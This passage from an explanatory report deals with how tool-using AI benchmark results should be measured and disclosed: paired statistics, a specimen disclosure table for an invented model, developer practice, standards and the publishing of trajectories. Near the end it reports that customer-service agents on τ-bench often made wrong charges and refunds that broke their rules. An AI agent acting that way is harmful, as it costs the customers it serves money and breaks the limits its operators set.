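The five-condition design is enough to measure how much the full system's score would fall without search, cropping or Python. Adding the other three conditions on a random 100 items would bring the total to 8,400 runs and give rough estimates of the missing quantities.

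The benchmark should mix items that need all three tools with items that need only one or two. If every item needed all three, a model would score close to zero in seven of the eight conditions, and most of the 12,000 runs would provide little information. A further group of items that need no tools would show whether having tools makes the model worse on questions it can already answer.

The evaluator should interleave runs from the different conditions. If all the no-tool runs took place in March and all the others in April, a change to a hosted model could be mistaken for an effect of the tools.

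### Comparing the same items

Every item appears in every condition, and the analysis should use this. Suppose a model answers 300 of the 500 items correctly without tools (60%) and 325 with all three (65%), counting one run per condition:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without tools** | 265 | 35 |
| **Wrong without tools** | 60 | 140 |

Tools fixed 60 items and broke 35, so the gain is:

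(60 − 35) / 500 = 5 points

The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary from one sample of items to another. For paired results, it depends on the items whose outcome changed:

√(60 + 35 − (60 − 35)² / 500) / 500 = 1.9 points

An analyst who treated the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would get a larger figure:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 500) = 3.1 points

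The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. With pairing, the gain is probably between 1.2 and 8.8 points, which favours a real improvement. Without pairing, the range is −1.0 to 11.0, so it seems unclear whether tools help at all. Matching the paired precision with separate sets of questions would take about 1,250 items in each condition instead of 500.

Pairing helps because some items are easy and others are hard in both conditions. Comparing each item's results across the two conditions removes that variation. The same method works for comparing two models, or their tool gains, on the same items.

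### Repeated runs and related items

With three repeats, the evaluator should average the runs for each item in each condition, then subtract one average from the other. This gives 500 differences, one per item. Treating the repeats as 1,500 separate items would make the result look more precise than it is, because repeated attempts at one question give little information about other questions.

In the example above, the variance of the single-run differences is 0.1875. Part of this comes from real differences between items in how much tools help, and part from chance variation between runs. If the parts are 0.0875 and 0.1000, three repeats reduce only the second:

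√((0.0875 + 0.1000 / 3) / 500) = 1.6 points

Mistakenly treating the benchmark as having 1,500 items would give a standard error of 1.1 points. Even unlimited repeats could not bring the true standard error below 1.3 points, because the benchmark would still have only 500 items. After a few repeats, extra money is better spent on new items.

The calculation also assumes that the items are unrelated. If the evaluator writes five questions about each of 100 photographs, a model that misreads one sign may get all five wrong. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by:

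√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between their differences. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.1 points, so the 500 items give only about as much precision as 280 unrelated ones. An evaluator limited to 500 questions would therefore learn more by asking one question about each of 500 photographs than five about each of 100.

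## What should a report of a tool-using evaluation disclose?

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, Alder 2, scored "62% with tools" on a 500-question benchmark. (The model and all its figures are invented.) A reader cannot tell from this claim:

- what the model would have scored without tools
- which tools it had, and whether it searched the live web
- how many tokens it could use, and how often it ran out
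- whether 62% is a single run, an average or the best of several
- whether any answers came from leaked copies of the test
- who ran the test, and how they counted refusals and crashes

Gaps like these can hide large differences. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023. Its published scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, include 63.7 and 48.8, because the evaluators used different software to run the test. More recently, one of OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra rose from 63 to 99 when the adapter connecting the model to the test changed.

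### A complete entry

In the example below, Alder 2 has live web search, an image cropper and a Python interpreter. The last column shows what readers lose if the evaluator leaves a field out.

| Field | Specimen entry | What readers cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Alder 2, version of October 2, 2026, through the developer's own service; high reasoning effort; default safeguards | Compare it with another version or effort setting |
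| Evaluator | Independent laboratory; the developer paid for model use | Judge whether the evaluator had an interest in the result |
| Score with tools | 62.0% (930 of 1,500 attempts), ±3.7 points; results for each item published | Tell a real lead from chance |
| No-tool score | 48.4% (726 of 1,500 attempts); tool gain 13.6 points, ±3.1 | Tell how much the tools added |
| Runs | Three attempts per item in each condition, averaged; October 14–16, 2026 | Compare it with a best-of-three score, or with a test on a later version of the web |
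| Search | Fernsearch, version 3, live index, on Fernsearch's servers | Compare it with a model that used another search engine |
| Cropper and Python | Cropper 1.2, using original image files; Python 3.13 with 8 GB of memory and no internet; both on the evaluator's machines | Repeat the test, or tell whether a tool's limits caused failures |
| Harness and prompts | Harness code at commit 4e1c9a7; prompts published; six versions tried on 60 other questions | Judge whether weak elicitation lowered the score |
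| Budget | 400,000 tokens per attempt in both conditions, including reasoning and tool results | Compare it with a model that had a different limit |
| Actual use | Median of 61,000 tokens and seven calls with tools; 105 attempts hit the limit and failed; $0.38 per attempt with tools, $0.09 without | Compare value for money, or tell how much the limit mattered |
| Blocklist | 43 sites removed from search results; list published | Compare it with a test that blocked other sites |
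| Contamination check | A model read all 1,500 attempts with tools and flagged 21; people confirmed 12 leaks, and the evaluator marked them wrong | Tell how many right answers came from leaks |
| Failures | Nine attempts repeated after a search outage; 15 refusals marked wrong; no items dropped | Compare it with a test that left failures out |
| Grader | Birch 1.2, a language model; prompt published; agreed with people on 194 of 200 answers | Compare it with a score from a stricter or more lenient grader |
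| Trajectories | Full logs for 100 public items; outside auditors can read the rest; the developer withholds raw reasoning | Check the evaluator's account of what happened |

Now suppose the developer of a rival model, Rowan, reports only "66% with tools". Rowan's four-point lead is slightly larger than the margin of error on Alder 2's score, but Rowan's score has a margin too. If both are 3.7 points and the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is:

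√(3.7² + 3.7²) = 5.2 points

A paired comparison would probably be more precise, but it needs Rowan's results for each item.

Omitting the token budget is just as serious. Alder 2 ran out of tokens in 7% of its attempts. If a larger budget had let it complete half of those successfully, Alder 2 would have scored 65.5%, almost the same as Rowan.

An evaluator could report several scores for Alder 2 from the same runs. Counting the 12 leaked answers as correct would give 62.8%, leaving out the 15 refusals would give 62.6%, and doing both would give 63.4%. Each figure is defensible if the evaluator explains it in the report, but comparing Alder 2's strictest score with Rowan's most generous one would be unfair.

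Some omissions matter only for certain comparisons. If a report left out the no-tool score, a customer could still use the 62% score to choose between complete products, but a researcher could not tell how much of it came from the tools. If the report left out only the trajectories, the comparison could still be sound, but readers would have to trust the evaluator's checks.

### What developers currently report

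Disclosure varies widely even on one well-known test. The table shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam from three developers' 2026 reports.

| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Does the developer name the tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 57.2 | No |

Anthropic's report is closest to the specimen. It gives both scores, names the tools, states the 1-million-token limit and describes a restriction on page fetching.

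The DeepSeek scores come from the developer's model card, as recorded by LLM Reference in October. DeepSeek ran the model at maximum reasoning effort but did not describe the tools. Tools raised the model's score by 17.3 points, which equals about 30% of the questions it missed without them, compared with about 10% for Fable 5.1. DeepSeek's search tool may have been very good, or it may have found leaked answers. Readers would need the tool list and a contamination check to judge. For the same reason, DeepSeek's 2.8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence that it has the better model.

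OpenAI opens its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. The opening sentences do not mention tools, budgets or harnesses, and people who quote the scores are likely to leave out these details too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, has a dated change log, which shows that OpenAI revised the alignment section six days later. In that revision, the company clarified which tests it had built after training and warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic also keeps a change log and has used it to record corrections as small as 0.1 points. These logs let readers check whether a score they are quoting is still current.

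Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, lists results and directs readers to another page for the methods. The separate page allows more detail, but anyone who copies a score from the card may omit how it was measured.

A report should disclose whether it leaves out failed responses or counts them as wrong, so that readers can allow for the rule when they compare scores. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation*, a method note from February 2026, left out Claude Opus 4.6's results on two science and mathematics olympiads because the model returned empty responses, and GPT-5.2's results on Codeforces, a programming contest, because of repeated connection timeouts. By contrast, Han and colleagues counted refusals and failed responses as wrong in Science Edge Evaluation, which lowered the scores of Claude models that refused some questions about viruses.

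Outside evaluators sometimes have little choice of tools, but they can still disclose them. Epoch AI had to test Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older Google model, through the Gemini app because Google offered no other access. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that the app gave the model built-in code and search tools. Without that disclosure, readers could have thought the model did the math without tools.

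### Artificial Analysis's method

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines nine tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of questions, the number of repeats and the scoring method for each test in version 5.0, along with whether the model may use tools and whether the test is private. The company also publishes several of its grading prompts and a version history.

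The six tests with tools make up 70% of the index and the three without make up 30%, so the index doesn't estimate performance with tools and unaided performance separately. A model could rise in the ranking because it got better at using a command line, even if its knowledge hadn't improved. The separate test scores are more useful to readers interested in one kind of performance.

The tool column contains only a tick or a cross, so readers can't tell from it which tools the model had or how long it could use them. For some tests, another column includes a clue, such as "terminal-based task execution".

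HLE-Diamond, one of the tests without tools, has 1,000 questions. Despite the similar name, a score on it is not comparable with a developer's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, because the two tests use different sets of questions and only the second allows tools.

### Which standards apply, and are they binding?

Most reporting standards are voluntary, and none of the main ones fully covers tool use.

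The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, that covers both language models and AI agents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31.

NIST's draft best practices treat internet access as an especially important choice because it can lead to contamination (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The draft also recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. Princeton University notes that the draft suggests reporting results for individual items as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

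*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, along with the grader's logs. It also asks them to record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and reasoning effort. The network, a group of government bodies that study AI evaluation, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its guidance, issued in July, still cited NIST's first draft.

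The network asks evaluators to record which elicitation settings they tried, which they rejected and why. They should not tune prompts on the questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. On a 500-question benchmark, this would leave 100 to 150 questions for the final test and roughly double the margin of error. The evaluator in the specimen avoids this problem by tuning on 60 other questions.

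This guidance would cover much of the specimen, but the network places tests of AI agents outside its scope. The network says many of the same practices apply to agent tests, but refers readers elsewhere for advice on harnesses and sandboxes. The guidance therefore gives the least detail on the fields that matter most for chained tool use.

STREAM, a voluntary standard for AI developers' model reports, was initially designed for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it are meant to disclose what they test, how they test it and how the results affect their decisions. Because its subject is narrow, a developer could follow it closely and still publish a mathematics score without giving any details of the tools.

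The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets stricter requirements for developers who sign it. According to the International Network, the code's appendix on safety and security requires evaluations to show that the result is not an artefact of the test setup, that it holds outside the test, and that others can reproduce it. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

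### Shared formats for results

A shared format makes reports easier to compare but doesn't ensure that they are complete. Batzner and colleagues developed Every Eval Ever as a common format and a public database. By May 2026, the database held results for 22,235 models, drawn from 31 reporting formats.

Each record can include who ran the evaluation, how they accessed the model, the settings and the uncertainty. For agents, it can also include the tools and sandbox, and an optional file holds every tool call. Batzner and colleagues deliberately require very little so that the database can include older results with missing details. When a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of substituting a default. The format could hold nearly everything in the specimen, but the database would also accept an entry with much less detail.

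Contributors are still revising the format. In EvalEval's *Review summary* of version 0.2.2, one reviewer asked whether two runs of the same model with different settings would share an identifier, and another replied that each new run would get its own. If runs shared an identifier, a model's scores with and without tools could get mixed up.

Hugging Face's format for results on its site requires even less. Its *Hub documentation* lists only the dataset, the task and the score as required. A "no-tools" note and a link to the logs are optional. To compare models fairly, a leaderboard could make the tool condition compulsory and leave the other optional fields as they are.

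### Should evaluators publish trajectories?

The main argument for publishing transcripts is that scores can hide serious faults. Princeton researchers used a language model to check transcripts from the customer service benchmark τ-bench against a set of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Princeton University therefore wants NIST to treat access to transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of AI agents.

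Developers can fairly withhold some material from full logs to protect trade secrets, such as how their harness works or how a model reasons. This doesn't justify leaving out the basic fields, because naming the search engine or stating the token limit gives competitors little help. Developers can also remove confidential prompts from a log while leaving the tool calls and results.

Evaluators can also give different readers different levels of access. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. This approach also suits tests of dangerous abilities, where someone could learn from a public log how to carry out an attack.

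Many developers share details privately with government AI safety institutes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that this is not enough, partly because pre-release testing can be rushed. Public reports would let more experts find mistakes. Private access is therefore most useful when the auditors can publish their conclusions, even if they cannot publish the logs.

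Another objection to publishing logs is that they leak the test to later search agents. ISED warns that developers can also use released questions to generate similar ones for training. It concludes that evaluators need to withhold a large share of a test to reduce contamination substantially, although experts disagree about how much.

Withholding only a few questions gives a weak check. Han and colleagues released 1,049 of the 1,116 questions in Science Edge Evaluation and withheld the other 67. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

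The specimen handles this by publishing logs for 100 items and letting auditors read the other 400. Evaluators could also release the remaining logs once the benchmark is no longer in use. That may happen soon, since Artificial Analysis already lists 14 tests as "legacy", including AIME 2025. Before releasing the logs, evaluators should check that a newer version of the benchmark doesn't reuse its questions.

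Auditors can also keep their questions secret from the developer. Google DeepMind (2026) did this in a double-blind pilot, which used cryptographic evidence to back up the secrecy on both sides. The public still has to trust the evaluator's report.

Better reporting costs money. In the specimen, the no-tool runs added $135 to the $570 spent on runs with tools, an increase of 24%. The harness already records most of the other information, so publishing it should add little to the cost.

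Reviewing the logs is harder to do cheaply. Twelve of Alder 2's 1,500 attempts contained leaked answers. If the evaluator had read only 50 attempts chosen at random, the chance of missing all 12 would have been about 67%:

(1 − 12/1,500)⁵⁰ = 0.67

CAISI recommends using AI tools to review transcripts and encourages evaluators to explain their review methods when they report results. An evaluator who checks only a sample should report the sample size, because finding no leaks in 50 attempts is much weaker evidence than finding none in 1,500.
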